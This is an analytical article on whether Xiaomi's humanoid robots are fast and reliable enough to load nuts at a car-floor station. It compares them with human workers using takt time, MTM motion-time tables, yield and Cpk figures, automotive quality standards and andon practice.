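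### What the 76 seconds describes

The 76 seconds is the plant's takt time, which managers can set without timing anyone at the nut station. The plant's early output is consistent with Xiaomi's description of 76 seconds as its fastest pace, not its usual one. The Beijing Foreign Affairs Office says the factory built 100,000 cars within 230 days. At one car every 76 seconds, that output would take about 2,100 hours, or just over nine hours a day. The plant must have been idle the rest of the time or, as is likely for a new factory, often run more slowly.

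RoboHorizon's *Xiaomi Robot Hits 90% Success Rate* argues that the robots were slow and need to get "a whole lot faster", because they took 76 seconds over a single task while the factory can produce an entire SU7 every 76 seconds.

A line can finish a car every 76 seconds even though each car takes much longer to build, because the stations all work at the same time, each on a different car. Each station has the full 76 seconds for its own small part of the job. If a line had 300 stations in a row, every car would spend 300 × 76 seconds on it, or 6 hours and 20 minutes, and a finished car would still come off the end every 76 seconds. By RoboHorizon's reasoning, a person who fits one seat every 76 seconds would also be too slow.

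TechRepublic makes the opposite mistake when it infers from the same figure that the robots "had to move at human speed, or faster". If a person could do the job in 10 seconds, a robot could take seven times as long and still finish within the 76-second cycle.

Wilkins's claim that a pair of humans "could undoubtedly perform the task faster" is easier to defend. His evidence is again the 76 seconds, which can't support it. The claim could still be true, and standard engineering tables allow a rough check.

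### How long would a person need?

Industrial engineers can estimate how long a manual job takes without a stopwatch by using a predetermined motion time system. They split the job into basic motions, such as reaching and grasping, and look up a standard time for each. One widely used system is MTM-1 (Methods-Time Measurement). Its unit, the TMU, is a hundred-thousandth of an hour, or 0.036 seconds. The times are for a trained worker at a normal pace.

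The table below applies values from the MTM Association's *MTM-1 Data Card* (2019) to one nut. It assumes the feeder and the positioning pin are each about 50 cm from the worker's resting hand, or from each other. That distance is a guess, but 辛 describes the March robots as standing in place, so the feeder and pin must have been within arm's reach.

| Motion | Simple case (TMU) | Cautious case (TMU) |
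|---|---|---|
| Reach 50 cm for the nut | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Grasp it | 2.0 | 9.1 |
| Move it 50 cm to the pin | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Position it on the pin | 25.3 | 53.4 |
| Press it down | – | 16.2 |
| Look to check it | – | 7.3 |
| Let go | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **69.5** | **129.4** |
| **In seconds** | **2.5** | **4.7** |

In the simple case, the feeder presents one nut at a time, and the nut fits over the pin with light pressure. In the cautious case, the worker picks the nut out of a jumble, the fit is tighter than 0.4 mm either way, and the nut fits at only one angle. The worker then regrips the nut, pushes it down and looks at it.

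Positioning, the step that gives the robots trouble, is also the slowest step for a person, taking more than a third of the time in both cases. Even with the tight fit, the MTM-1 estimate for this step is less than two seconds, because MTM-1 assumes that people can line up a part and feel it engage in one practised movement.

The guess about distance matters less. If the distance were 80 cm instead of 50, the reach and the move would together take 0.7 seconds longer. Walking two steps to the feeder and two back would add 2.2 seconds, at 0.54 seconds a step.

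Two coarser systems give similar times. In the MTM Association's *MTM-2 datacard* (2021), which combines the basic motions into "get" and "put", one nut takes 23 + 41 = 64 TMU, or 2.3 seconds, assuming the worker has to correct the placement more than once. The MTM Association's *MTM-MEK Basic Operations* (2019), a system for small-batch work with less practised routines, allows 90 TMU, or 3.2 seconds, for getting and precisely placing a small part within 80 cm. For distances of up to two metres with a bend, it allows 190 TMU, or 6.8 seconds, which is probably more than this station ever requires.

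All three cards carry a warning against using the tables without proper training. A trained analyst would watch the station first and might find motions that are missing here, such as leaning over the casting. The tables also leave out allowances for rest and fatigue, which planners add separately. A 15% allowance would raise the range for one nut to between 2.9 and 5.4 seconds. A nut would occasionally jam for a person too, and positioning and pressing it a second time would add another 2.5 seconds in the cautious case.

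For more than one nut, the simplest assumption is that the worker repeats the whole sequence:

| Nuts on each side | Worker's time per side | Share of 76 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5–4.7 s | 3–6% |
| 2 | 5.0–9.3 s | 7–12% |
| 3 | 7.5–14.0 s | 10–18% |
| 6 | 15.0–28.0 s | 20–37% |

Real workers would probably do a little better, since they could take several nuts from the feeder at a time. They couldn't save much by using both hands at once, at least with a tight fit. The MTM-1 card lists tight positioning as always difficult to do with both hands simultaneously, so analysts count each hand's time in full.

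A worker would need to place between 16 and 30 nuts on one side to fill 76 seconds. Xiaomi did not publish how many nuts the task involves, but nothing in its description suggests a number close to that. So Wilkins is very likely right that two people could load the nuts in well under 76 seconds.

Whether they would beat the robots, and by how much, depends on how long the robots took, which Xiaomi hasn't disclosed either. In the worst case, each robot placed one nut and needed the entire 76 seconds, which would make it 16 to 30 times slower than a person. But the station's slide table and tightening unit also need part of the cycle, and the robots may not have been able to reach the pins during that part. If the machinery blocked the pins for 40 seconds and each robot placed three nuts in the remaining 36, each nut took 12 seconds at most, and the robots were no more than about three to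 five times slower than a person.

The 76-second cycle doesn't rule out that the robots were as fast as people, because a quick robot would have waited for the next floor. The other evidence suggests they were slower. Wilkins describes the robots in Xiaomi's video as placing the nuts "gingerly", and Lei conceded that they might look clumsy. Xiaomi's pictures also show them nudging nuts into place with a series of small adjustments, a task for which the MTM tables allow a person a second or two.

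### Why a worker would seldom do only this

On a line with a fixed takt, a faster worker doesn't produce more cars. If two people load the nuts in 10 seconds, they wait 66 seconds for the next floor, and the plant pays them for that time. Planners avoid this through line balancing, dividing the work so that each station's share takes nearly the full takt but no longer.

*Intelligent humanoids in manufacturing to address worker shortage and skill gaps* (2023) works through a small example, a proposed cell in which people and humanoids build medical ventilators. One ventilator needs 803 seconds of work. The cell has 27,000 seconds a day to build 167 of them, which gives a takt of 161 seconds. The smallest possible number of stations is therefore:

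803 ÷ 161 ≈ 4.99, rounded up to 5

The design spreads 21 tasks over five stations, three with people and two with humanoids, so that each has 160 or 161 seconds of work. Engineers measure how well such a plan uses its stations by dividing the work by the time available:

balance efficiency = total work content ÷ (number of stations × takt time)

Here that is 803 ÷ (5 × 161), or 99.8%. This is a planned figure, and a real cell could hardly run that way, because tasks take slightly longer on some cycles and a station with no slack would overrun its takt each time.

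If one worker stood on each side and did nothing but place three nuts per cycle, the balance efficiency by the same formula would be at most 18%. Such a post would be unusual, because a planner would normally look for more work to add. Some plants do have posts like this, where a machine needs an attendant and there is nothing else to do nearby.

Human workers in car plants do a lot in each cycle. The Lean Thinker's *Learning To Sensei* (2009) quotes an example from Steven Spear's research on Toyota. At the company's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, a worker had 55 seconds to complete the seven tasks needed to fit the right front seat of a Camry while the car moved through the work zone. That is just under eight seconds per task. At that rate, a worker would complete nine or ten tasks in Xiaomi's 76 seconds, and loading a few nuts would be one or two of them.

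NUMMI, a California plant that Toyota and General Motors ran together until 2010, produced a car every 60 seconds, and all the work at each station had to fit into that time, according to the Association for Manufacturing Excellence. That is 60 cars per hour, compared with about 65 for Georgetown and 47 for Xiaomi. The two American examples are decades old, and every plant changes its pace when its sales change, but they suggest that 76 seconds is an ordinary, slightly relaxed pace for a large car plant.

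Figures for utilisation, the share of the takt that car workers spend working, are harder to find than takt times. The Georgetown example is a planned time for one job, which gives little indication of how often people finish early or wait for parts. On the rough assumption that planners fill 90% of the takt, a worker on Xiaomi's line would have about 68 seconds of work per car.

On that assumption, one person could do the work of both robots. Three nuts on each side would take 28 seconds in the cautious case. Walking ten steps around the casting would add 5.4 seconds, for a total of about 33 seconds, less than half the takt. The worker would need to walk round only once per cycle, since each cycle could start on the side where the last one ended. Even with six nuts on each side, the total would be 61 seconds. One person might still be impractical if the machinery left the pins free for only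 a short time, or if a safety fence separated the two sides. Xiaomi hasn't said how many people normally work at the station, so a pair of humans may not be the right comparison for the two robots.

### What spare time is worth

An eight-hour shift at full pace produces 379 cars, so each second a worker saves or wastes per car adds up to a little over six minutes per shift. A worker who loads three nuts in 14 seconds and has no other job would have about 54 spare seconds per cycle that planners could otherwise fill with work, which adds up to 5.7 hours of paid waiting per shift.

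The same arithmetic gives the amount of human work that the robots could take over. With between one and three nuts on each side, the nut loading amounts to between 5 and 28 seconds of human work per car, counting both sides. Over 379 cars:

5 × 379 ≈ 1,900 seconds, or about half an hour

28 × 379 ≈ 10,600 seconds, or about three hours

Two robots that did the job perfectly for eight hours would therefore replace between half an hour and three hours of human work, much less than the two full shifts their number might suggest.

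The plant's saving depends on what its workers do with the rest of the cycle. If one or two people stand at the station and only load nuts, robots would free all of their paid time, including the time they spend waiting. If they also do other jobs there, such as checking castings or refilling the feeder, someone still has to do those, and the robots would save only the time spent loading nuts. The plant could then cut a post only by adding the remaining work to other people's jobs.

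Redistributing work along an assembly line can be difficult. *A Multi-Worker Assembly Line Rebalancing with Spatial and Ergonomic Considerations* (2025) describes a construction-equipment maker whose engineers rebalance an engine-hood line by hand when seasonal demand changes. They move tasks and workers between stations based on experience, which keeps production going but takes a long time, and they usually consider only a few of the possible arrangements. Several people work on the same hood at once, so any new plan also has to keep them out of each other's way. Existing software doesn't fully capture such limits.

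Xiaomi's nut station is in the die-casting workshop, so planners can't fill a worker's spare 50 seconds there with fitting seats, which happens in another building or at least another part of the plant. They can only use nearby jobs that suit the same takt. If there are none, the worker waits most of the time and the extra speed is of almost no use to Xiaomi, so a slower robot would do just as well if it were as reliable.

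Robots can use spare time to correct mistakes. A robot that finishes in 50 seconds has 26 left, enough to detect a badly seated nut and try again. Xiaomi's robots already seem to have used some of their time this way, which is one reason a faster hand could also raise the success rate. With longer gaps, a robot could tend a second fixture, but only if the fixture were within reach or the robot could walk to it in time.

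### Measurements that would settle the comparison

Xiaomi could answer most of these questions by timing the robots. The most useful measurement is how long each robot is busy in a cycle, from when it reaches for the first nut until its hand is clear of the last pin. An average would not be enough, because a robot that takes 40 seconds on most cycles and 90 on every tenth one averages 45 but would still hold up the line several times an hour. According to The Lean Thinker, Toyota's method is to compare the actual time with the planned time on every cycle. The robots' software could record the actual times automatically.

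The same measurement for a trained worker, at the same station and with the same number of nuts, would replace the MTM estimate. For a fair comparison, it would have to count only properly seated nuts and cover a whole shift, since a person who can place a nut in 2.5 seconds won't do so every time. Xiaomi would also need to state how long the pins are free in each cycle. Without that, nobody can tell whether a robot that took 35 seconds had plenty of time or only just made it.

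Calculating the labour saved would also require a list of everything the worker does in a cycle and the number of workers at the station. Car plants keep such lists as standard operating procedures. 钟 reports that Xiaomi drew on 1,827 of the 2,579 procedures from 16 typical sections of its general assembly workshop to collect data for training a new robot hand, which it presented in October. The nut station is in a different workshop, but since Xiaomi records its workers' movements in such detail, it very probably knows how long one of them takes to load a nut.

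## How reliable does a station on a car line have to be?

The nearest benchmark is the workers who do the same job at the nut station. According to Xiaomi's July comparison, their pass rate is about 99%, compared with 98% for the robots.

### One point below the workers

At a 98% success rate, robots fail 20 times in 1,000 attempts, twice as often as workers, who fail 10 times at 99%. In March the robots failed about ten times as often as workers. Xiaomi eliminated roughly four-fifths of the robots' failures between March and July and would have to halve the rest to match the workers.

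Xiaomi does not seem to have stated the 99% human pass rate itself. Phoenix's technology channel reports the company as saying that the robots were 1% short of the human pass rate, and so of a permanent job. 钟 also gives only the one-point gap in the body of the article, and the 99% appears in an AI-written summary above it. If Xiaomi rounded both the robots' 98% and the gap, the comparison is much less precise. Robots at 97.6% with a gap of 0.6 points would fail 1.3 times as often as people, while robots at 98.4% with a gap of 1.4 points would fail eight times as often.

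Xiaomi's success rate for the robots and its pass rate for the workers, which TechNode translates as "qualification rate", may also measure different things. A pass rate normally describes finished work. A worker who fumbles a nut and picks up another still finishes a good floor, but Xiaomi may have counted the same slip by a robot as a failure.

The comparison also depends on whether the human figure of 99% covers one side of the floor or both. If it is the rate for one worker on one side, two such workers would get both sides right in 0.99 × 0.99, or 98%, of cycles, and the robots would already have caught up in July.

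One failure in 100 is a lot for a trained person seating a nut, and some of these failures may have nothing to do with skill. For example, nobody can seat a nut with a damaged spline. The robots get their nuts from the same supply, so bad parts would make them fail too. If bad parts caused all of the workers' failures, only about half of the robots' failures in July would be due to the robots themselves.

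Xiaomi would need about 2,300 attempts by robots and as many by people to have an 80% chance of telling a 98% success rate from a 99% one with a standard statistical test. At 76 seconds per attempt, each group would have to work for about 49 hours.

### Yield, ppm and capability

Factories usually describe the reliability of a station by its first-pass yield, the share of units it completes correctly without repair or a second attempt:

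first-pass yield = units right first time ÷ units that entered the station

If 90 of 100 floors come out of a station right and workers repair the other ten, the first-pass yield is 90%, even though all 100 leave in good condition. Xiaomi's success rate is a similar measure but probably a little less strict, since it seems to count as successes nuts that a robot nudged into place after a poor start.

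Percentages are awkward when defects are rare, so engineers count defects in parts per million (ppm) instead. One per cent is 10,000 ppm, so the robots' failure rate was 98,000 ppm in March and 20,000 ppm in July, and the workers' is about 10,000 ppm.

For anything that an engineer can measure on a scale, such as a position or a torque, the car industry also uses a process capability index, Cpk. It compares the room a process has with the room it uses:

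Cpk = distance from the process average to the nearer limit ÷ 3*σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the results scatter. A higher Cpk means fewer parts outside the limits. Suppose a part has to sit within 0.5 mm of its target and the placements have a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. If the placements centre exactly on the target, Cpk is 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or 1.67. If their average drifts 0.1 mm to one side, only 0.4 mm remains on that side and Cpk falls to 1.33.

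A nut that is either seated or not has no Cpk of its own. But one can work out which Cpk would produce the same failure rate, assuming that the results follow a bell curve centred on the target:

| | Success rate | ppm | One failure in | Equivalent Cpk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, March | 90.2% | 98,000 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Robots, July | 98% | 20,000 | 50 | 0.78 |
| Workers (implied) | 99% | 10,000 | 100 | 0.86 |
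| Cpk of 1.00 | 99.73% | 2,700 | 370 | 1.00 |
| Cpk of 1.33 | 99.994% | 63 | 16,000 | 1.33 |
| Cpk of 1.67 | 99.99994% | 0.6 | 1.7 million | 1.67 |

The last two rows show the thresholds that carmakers commonly use. Xiaomi's human workers fall far short of them, which hints that the thresholds and the success rates describe different stages of the work.

### What the quality manuals require

Before delivering a new part in volume, a supplier normally has to go through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP), set out in a manual from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body. As part of PPAP, the supplier calculates a capability index for the part's important characteristics. In the 1995 edition, a value above 1.67 means the production process probably meets the customer's requirements, and a value between 1.33 and 1.67 means it may not. These values apply to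 Ppk, which is similar to Cpk but also includes slow drifts over the whole study.

At the time, Ford's engine and transmission business required a Ppk of at least 1.67 and a Cpk of at least 1.33 for significant characteristics. Both numbers have become so customary that engineers lose track of where they came from. On a quality-management forum, for example, vasileDR cites the fourth edition of the PPAP manual for the 1.67 in initial studies, then asks which document sets the 1.33 for series production.

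IATF 16949, the car industry's standard for quality management, sets no minimum success rate for a workstation. It does require zero defects when a supplier judges a batch by a pass-or-fail sample, so one bad part in the sample is enough to reject the batch. Customers add their own conditions, which suppliers pass on to their own suppliers. For example, SMP Automotive's *Ford Motor Company Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers (Tiern)* (2025) gives SMP's suppliers an extract of Ford's June 2025 conditions. The seat maker Adient (2023) expects every supplier to follow a "zero-defect quality approach" and requires IATF 16949 certification from those whose materials go into its products.

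All of these rules concern the parts that a supplier delivers. They do not forbid failures inside the supplier's factory, provided that the supplier finds the bad parts and keeps them there. What counts for the customer is the number of escapes, the defects that leave the station undetected:

escape rate = failure rate × share of failures that go undetected

At the robots' July failure rate of 20,000 ppm, the station would have to catch 99.7% of failures to reduce escapes to 63 ppm, the equivalent of a Cpk of 1.33. At the March rate of 98,000 ppm, it would have to catch 99.94%. Even at the workers' rate of 10,000 ppm, it would have to catch 99.4%. A sensor can easily detect a missing nut, so these detection rates are plausible for some kinds of failure, but they are much harder to reach for a nut that sits slightly crooked.

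The robot can also retry after a failure. If both attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, one retry raises a station's success rate from 90.2% to 99%, or from 98% to 99.96%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a jammed nut may still be stuck on the pin when the robot returns, and Xiaomi may already have counted some retries in its figures.

The industry rates the reliability of single process steps on a scale and sets no fixed limit. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a step can go wrong and rate each from 1 to 10 for how often it occurs. In AIAG's 2008 manual, a failure in at least one of every 10 parts rates a 10, one in 50 an 8, one in 100 a 7 and one in 10,000 a 4. The robots were a borderline 10 in March and had reached 8 by July, compared with 7 for the workers. Engineers can still use a process with a high rating, but they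 must look for better prevention or detection, giving priority to failures that are dangerous or hard to spot. AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, have since merged their methods in a joint handbook.

None of these requirements formally binds Xiaomi's nut station. The station supplies cast floors to the next workshop in the same plant, so Xiaomi can set its own limit. But the floors go into cars that have to meet the same expectations as other carmakers' cars, so the plant has to reach a similar standard at some point before the cars leave the factory.

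### A hundred stations in a row

A success rate that looks good at one station can be hopeless for a whole line. A car is free of faults only if every station got its part right, so the success rates multiply, just as they did for the steps in the bolt study. For *n* independent stations with the same success rate *p*, the result is what engineers call the rolled throughput yield:

share of cars without a fault = *p*ⁿ

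| Success rate at each station | After 10 stations | After 100 stations |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% | 36% | 0.003% |
| 98% | 82% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

If each station is 99% reliable, a line of a hundred stations produces an average of one fault per car. 37% of the cars have no faults, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. If every station were as reliable as the robots were in March, only about one car in 30,000 would have no faults.

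A hundred stations is a round number, and a real line may have more or fewer. Each station usually performs several tasks. If each had seven, like the Toyota seat-fitting job, a hundred stations would perform 700 tasks on each car. For 90% of cars to finish with no failed tasks, each task would have to succeed 99.985% of the time, a failure rate of 150 ppm.

The share of cars with a fault measures how many need attention during production, not how many reach customers with a fault. Workers often correct their own mistakes before the car moves on, and plants have inspection points and repair areas to catch and fix others. A plant can therefore run with stations at 99% if it has enough people to find and repair the faults.

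Xiaomi had humanoids at only one station in March, so their errors would affect fewer cars than if they worked at every station. Suppose the other 99 stations work at 99.99%. With the nut station at 90.2%, about 89% of cars would be free of faults. That share would rise to 97% with the station at July's level of 98%, and to 98% with human workers at 99%. At July's level, a single humanoid station would therefore produce about one more faulty car in 100 than human workers would, and a repair post beside the station could probably handle that.

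Ten humanoid stations at 98% would reduce the share of clean cars to 81%, compared with 90% for ten stations at the workers' rate. So the reliability a humanoid needs depends on how many the plant uses. Using large numbers of robots within five years, as Lei forecasts, would require higher reliability than a trial at one station.

### Ten thousand out of ten thousand

Lei's remark that a factory needs 10,000 successes out of 10,000 sets the strictest standard of all.

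A robot with a 99.99% success rate fails once in 10,000 attempts on average, but has only a 37% chance of completing 10,000 attempts without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it could fail only about 5 times per million attempts on average. At 76 seconds a cycle, 10,000 attempts would take 211 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts.

People at the nut station don't meet Lei's standard either. With a 99% success rate, they would fail about 100 times in 10,000 attempts. If the remark applied literally to each attempt, it would disqualify the workers Xiaomi uses as its benchmark. It makes more sense as a standard for the cars that leave the factory, after all the checks and repairs. Lei may have meant it only as a slogan, since he paired it with an equally round number for the laboratory.

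The remark does point to the real difficulty of proving high reliability. Under the statistical "rule of three", a test of *n* attempts with no failures gives 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Success rate to prove | Attempts without a failure | Time at 76 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 6 hours |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 63 hours |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 633 hours |

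Xiaomi's three-hour trial in March was too short to prove even a 99% success rate. With no failures in about 142 attempts, it could have shown only that the robots succeed at least 98% of the time. The trial could therefore reveal that the robots were too unreliable for a car line, but it could not confirm that they were reliable enough.

### A 99% target in a government form

A Chinese government template for work plans, from June 2026, contains a more modest number for humanoids. Its sample entry describes a factory where robots would plug test connectors into finished battery packs. Workers now do this by hand, and the quality varies from person to person. The connectors carry several hundred volts, so a spark can injure someone.

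The sample entry lists these requirements for the robot:

- a success rate of at least 99% for plugging in and unplugging
- no more than 15 seconds for each operation
- a position within 0.5 mm and an angle within 0.5 degrees of the target
- at least 98% accuracy in recognising the different sockets, cables and plugs.

The template is part of a notice issued by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which oversees state companies. The notice, which the state news agency Xinhua reported on 9 June, launched a campaign to train humanoids in real workplaces. In its official explanation, MIIT writes that the robots' software, hardware and fit with real workplaces still have shortcomings, and that it wants to take the robots from "usable" to "good to use".

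The 99% figure is an example of how to fill in a form, not a technical standard or a condition that humanoids must meet before a factory may use them. The sample entry uses placeholder names ("XX factory"), and the instructions tell applicants to enter their own requirements, specific enough for someone to check. China Policy's *real-world training drive targets mass robot deployment* gives deadlines of 30 June for work plans and 30 November for final reports. Robot users or independent bodies were to test the success rates, so applicants had some reason not to overpromise.

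Caixin's *China Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in Commercial Use by End-2026* (2026) gives the campaign's goal as more than 10,000 robots in commercial use, while Xinhua reports the weaker goal of developing the capacity to deploy robots on that scale. The campaign covers ten regions, including Beijing, so Xiaomi's plant could have taken part, but neither Xiaomi nor the ministry has said it did.

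The number still shows what officials considered a reasonable target, and they may have taken it from an existing case. CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, uses a humanoid for this kind of job. According to All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL*, the company reports that the robot connects the plugs successfully more than 99% of the time, with cycle times comparable to those of skilled workers. CATL has an interest in the robot's success because it backs Spirit AI, the start-up that built it. Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) reports only that CATL had begun testing such robots on its lines.

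Xiaomi's July result is one percentage point below the template's 99%, but a failed test plug does less harm than a failed nut. The plug comes off after the test, so if the robot misses the socket, it can usually try again without harming the battery. Because the nut stays in the car, a 99% success rate is easier to accept for the plug, where a failure mostly causes a delay.

The time limits are not comparable either, because the template's 15 seconds cover a single operation and Xiaomi's 76 seconds are a takt time. At 15 seconds per nut, a robot could place five nuts in one of Xiaomi's cycles if the pins were free the whole time.

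### Would a fixed machine do better?

The robots handle the step between the feeder and the tightening equipment, which are both fixed machines. An engineer automating that step would normally consider a simple mechanism that takes each nut from the feeder and sets it on the pin along the same path every time.

Xiaomi has not published a failure rate for its fixed machines or explained why it did not use one to load the nuts. Industry thresholds suggest what a plant would require. A loader whose placements met a Cpk of 1.33 would miss about one nut in 16,000, while the robots in July failed on one floor in 50. The Cpk figure is a design target, and a real loader would also stop for damaged nuts and feeder jams. Even so, a good machine could be much more reliable than the robots at a job that never changes.

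The usual objection to fixed automation, that it copes badly with surprises, is weaker at the nut station. In its account of Xiaomi's eight-hour run, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI writes that a conventional robot arm reports an error and stops as soon as a part slips or catches, then waits for someone to reset it. QbitAI's example is a soft plastic panel that bends in the hand. But a steel nut keeps its shape, and the feeder presents it in much the same way each time.

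Answering questions on Weibo in November, Lei argued instead that a humanoid can adapt to more jobs and settings without any change to its hardware. If Xiaomi redesigns the floor so that it no longer needs the nuts, a machine that can only load nuts becomes scrap, but a humanoid can move to another station. On this view, the plant accepts a lower success rate at each job in return for a machine that can do many.

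By July, Xiaomi's robots had taken on two further jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding empty parts bins. 辛 argues that this shows the robots' abilities carry over from one station to another, because the technical problems at each are completely different.

Reliability seems to carry over less well. In July, both new jobs had a 90% success rate, about the same as the nut station in March and eight points below the nut station's rate in July. A humanoid can walk to a new station in a minute, so the main drawback of moving it is the period in which it works badly at its new job. At the nut station, Xiaomi took four months to raise the success rate from 90.2% to 98%, even after earlier validation work in the same plant.

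The hardware has also changed. In October, Xiaomi presented a hand with 21 degrees of freedom (independent directions of movement), designed around the movements of its assembly workers. Lei's claim could still be true of a finished robot, but Xiaomi evidently expects some jobs to need a better hand than the one it started with.

In the government template, the reason for using a humanoid on the battery plugs is that the many battery models and small batches make conventional automation difficult. The nut station is nearly the opposite case, because one kind of part goes onto the same kind of pin up to 47 times an hour. Differences between the SU7 and YU7 floors might complicate the job a little, but otherwise it suits a fixed machine well. Xiaomi's choice of a humanoid is easier to understand as training for the robot than as the best way to load nuts.

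## What would the failed 9.8% mean on a working line?

Over an eight-hour shift of 379 cycles, robots working at the March success rate would fail on about 37 car floors. A person who spots a crooked nut in time can reseat it in seconds, so the plant would not necessarily lose 37 cars. But a nut that nobody notices may come loose after a customer buys the car.

### Where a bad placement can lead

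A badly placed nut can have five outcomes, and Xiaomi has published little about any of them:

| Outcome | What it costs | What Xiaomi disclosed for March |
|---|---|---|
| The robot corrects the nut in time | At most a few seconds | Pictures of corrected placements, but no count |
| A person reseats the nut in time | That person's time | No count of interventions |
| The station stops | Production time | Only that the three hours were continuous |
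| The floor moves on for later repair | Repair work, perhaps the casting | Nothing |
| Nobody notices | A car with a fault | Nothing |

Based on Xiaomi's word "internship", TechRepublic assumes that people stepped in, since interns make mistakes and someone fixes them before they become a problem. It does not report that anyone reseated a nut.

A bad nut probably has to be corrected before the 76 seconds are up, because the station's automatic unit still has to tighten the nuts. Until the unit starts, a hand can lift a bad nut off the pin. If the unit drives a crooked nut, the nut may cut a crooked thread. Someone would then have to remove the nut and repair the hole, or the plant would have to scrap a large casting. A well-designed station would therefore check the nuts before tightening them, but Xiaomi has not said whether this one does.

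### How a station notices a bad nut

The simplest check is a part-presence sensor, such as a switch that responds to metal or a camera aimed at the pin. It would detect a missing nut immediately, but it would pass a nut sitting at a slight tilt on the pin unless it also measured the nut's height.

The tightening tool can provide another check by measuring torque, but the toolmaker Desoutter warns in a manual that a tool can apply the right torque to a bad joint. This can happen, for example, when threads are crossed, meaning the fastener goes in at an angle and binds.

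Better tools also measure the angle the fastener turns through. Suppose a good nut needs five full turns, or 1,800 degrees, to reach its target torque. A crooked nut that binds after one turn reaches the same torque at 360 degrees, so the tool can reject it. If there is no nut, the torque never rises. *Torque and angle*, a guide from another toolmaker, Atlas Copco, says the angle can show whether a part of the joint, such as a washer, is missing.

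The method works only if good joints all turn through roughly the same angle. Desoutter's manual recommends torque control alone where the angle varies widely, because the angle then can't reveal a fault. Self-tapping nuts may be such a case, because they cut their own thread and the effort this takes probably varies with the hole and the metal. Xiaomi has not published what its tightening unit measures.

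Inspectors can also test joints after tightening. According to VDA (2024), a volume of the German car industry's quality manual, they mostly measure static torque, the torque on a joint at rest. The more important quantity is the preload, the force with which the joint clamps its parts together. Torque and preload are related in a complicated way, so the VDA considers a torque check weaker than a direct measurement.

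How much checking a joint needs depends on what would happen if it failed. VDI/VDE's *Minimum restrictions for application of fastening systems and tools* (2012), a guideline from two German engineering associations, sorts all threaded joints in cars into three categories:

- **A:** failure endangers life or health
- **B:** failure makes the car break down
- **C:** failure is not critical.

For each category, the VDI/VDE guideline sets minimum requirements for tools and error detection, with separate rules for automatic stations, hand-held systems and simple hand tools. Engineers must judge each joint on its own and may not count damage that spreads from one component to others. Germany's standards institute, DIN, lists the 2012 edition as current.

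Xiaomi has not said what the floor nuts hold, so their category is unknown. It also has not said whether it follows the German guideline. A nut that anchored a seat would presumably belong in category A, and one that held trim in category C. The same 9.8% failure rate would be far more serious for seat anchors than for trim, and a plant would pay for much stricter checks on the seat anchors.

### The stop cord and its grace period

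Car factories usually signal a fault on the line with an *andon*. Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* describes an overhead board with a number for each workstation or machine. A number lights up when a worker pulls a cord or presses a button, or when a machine's sensor detects a problem, and the team leader hurries over. If robots loaded the nuts, that station would need a sensor to trigger the signal, unless a person stayed there to watch.

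When a worker pulls the cord, the line keeps running to the end of the current job, and the supervisor uses that time to help fix the problem. Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes Toyota's description of this "fixed-position stop system". Toyota UK's *Andon* says the alert halts production automatically, but in a reply to a reader's question the company explains that the line stops only if the team leader can't solve the problem in time.

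The grace period is perhaps 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Jeffrey Liker and David Meier. If the line does stop, it stops when everyone has just finished a job, because interrupting people would cause new mistakes. Only one segment stops. Small stocks of unfinished cars between the segments, worth no more than about ten minutes of production in total, keep the others supplied for a while.

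The two available counts of such calls at Toyota's Georgetown plant differ widely. Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?* cites the plant's virtual tour, which gave 5,000 pulls a day for 2,000 vehicles, or 2.5 per vehicle. Lean Blog cites a 2007 BBC story that gave about 2,000 pulls a week, which would be 0.2 per vehicle assuming five working days and the same daily output.

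If every failure had led to a call for help, Xiaomi's nut station would have needed 0.098 calls per floor in March. Two such stations would have produced about as many calls per car as the whole Georgetown plant on the lower count, and 26 would have matched the higher count. Liker and Meier advise against introducing a stop cord until the process is stable and someone is free to respond, because constant calls overwhelm the people who answer them. By that standard, a station that needs help every 13 minutes would be a poor candidate for a cord.

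Automatic detection has one advantage over a cord, which is that a sensor triggers the alarm no matter how a manager might react. Lean Blog reports that workers at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cords only twice a week, which the BBC blamed on generations of mistrust between workers and managers.

### Failures in one shift

How much production the failures cost depends on how long each one holds up the station. The table gives two cases, a full cycle of 76 seconds and a shorter delay of 30 seconds:

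| Success rate | Failures in 379 cycles | Delay at 76 s each | Delay at 30 s each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robots, March) | 37 | 47 min | 19 min |
| 98% (robots, July) | 8 | 10 min | 4 min |
| 99% (workers, implied) | 4 | 5 min | 2 min |

In the worst case, the station would have to run 47 minutes longer to complete its 379 floors. If the shift ended on time, the station would complete about 345, 34 fewer. Because the March trial's sample was small, the average could be anywhere from 23 to 61 failures per shift.

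Xiaomi's nut station is in the die-casting workshop, so a delay there would not stop final assembly immediately. A ten-minute stock of finished floors between the station and the next workshop would be about eight floors, and each failure that lost a full cycle would use up one. The stock would run out in just under two hours at the March failure rate, but would last about eight and a half hours, slightly longer than a shift, at the July rate.

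The station could also catch up if it were able to run faster than the line. To make up for failures at the March rate, it would need a cycle time of 69 seconds or less:

76 ÷ 1.098 ≈ 69 seconds

At the July success rate, a 74.5-second cycle would be enough. The improvement from 90.2% to 98% therefore matters more than you would expect from the number of failures. In July, a modest stock of floors or 1.5 seconds of spare time per cycle could have made up for all the failures. Xiaomi has not disclosed how many floors are kept between the workshops or how fast the station can run.

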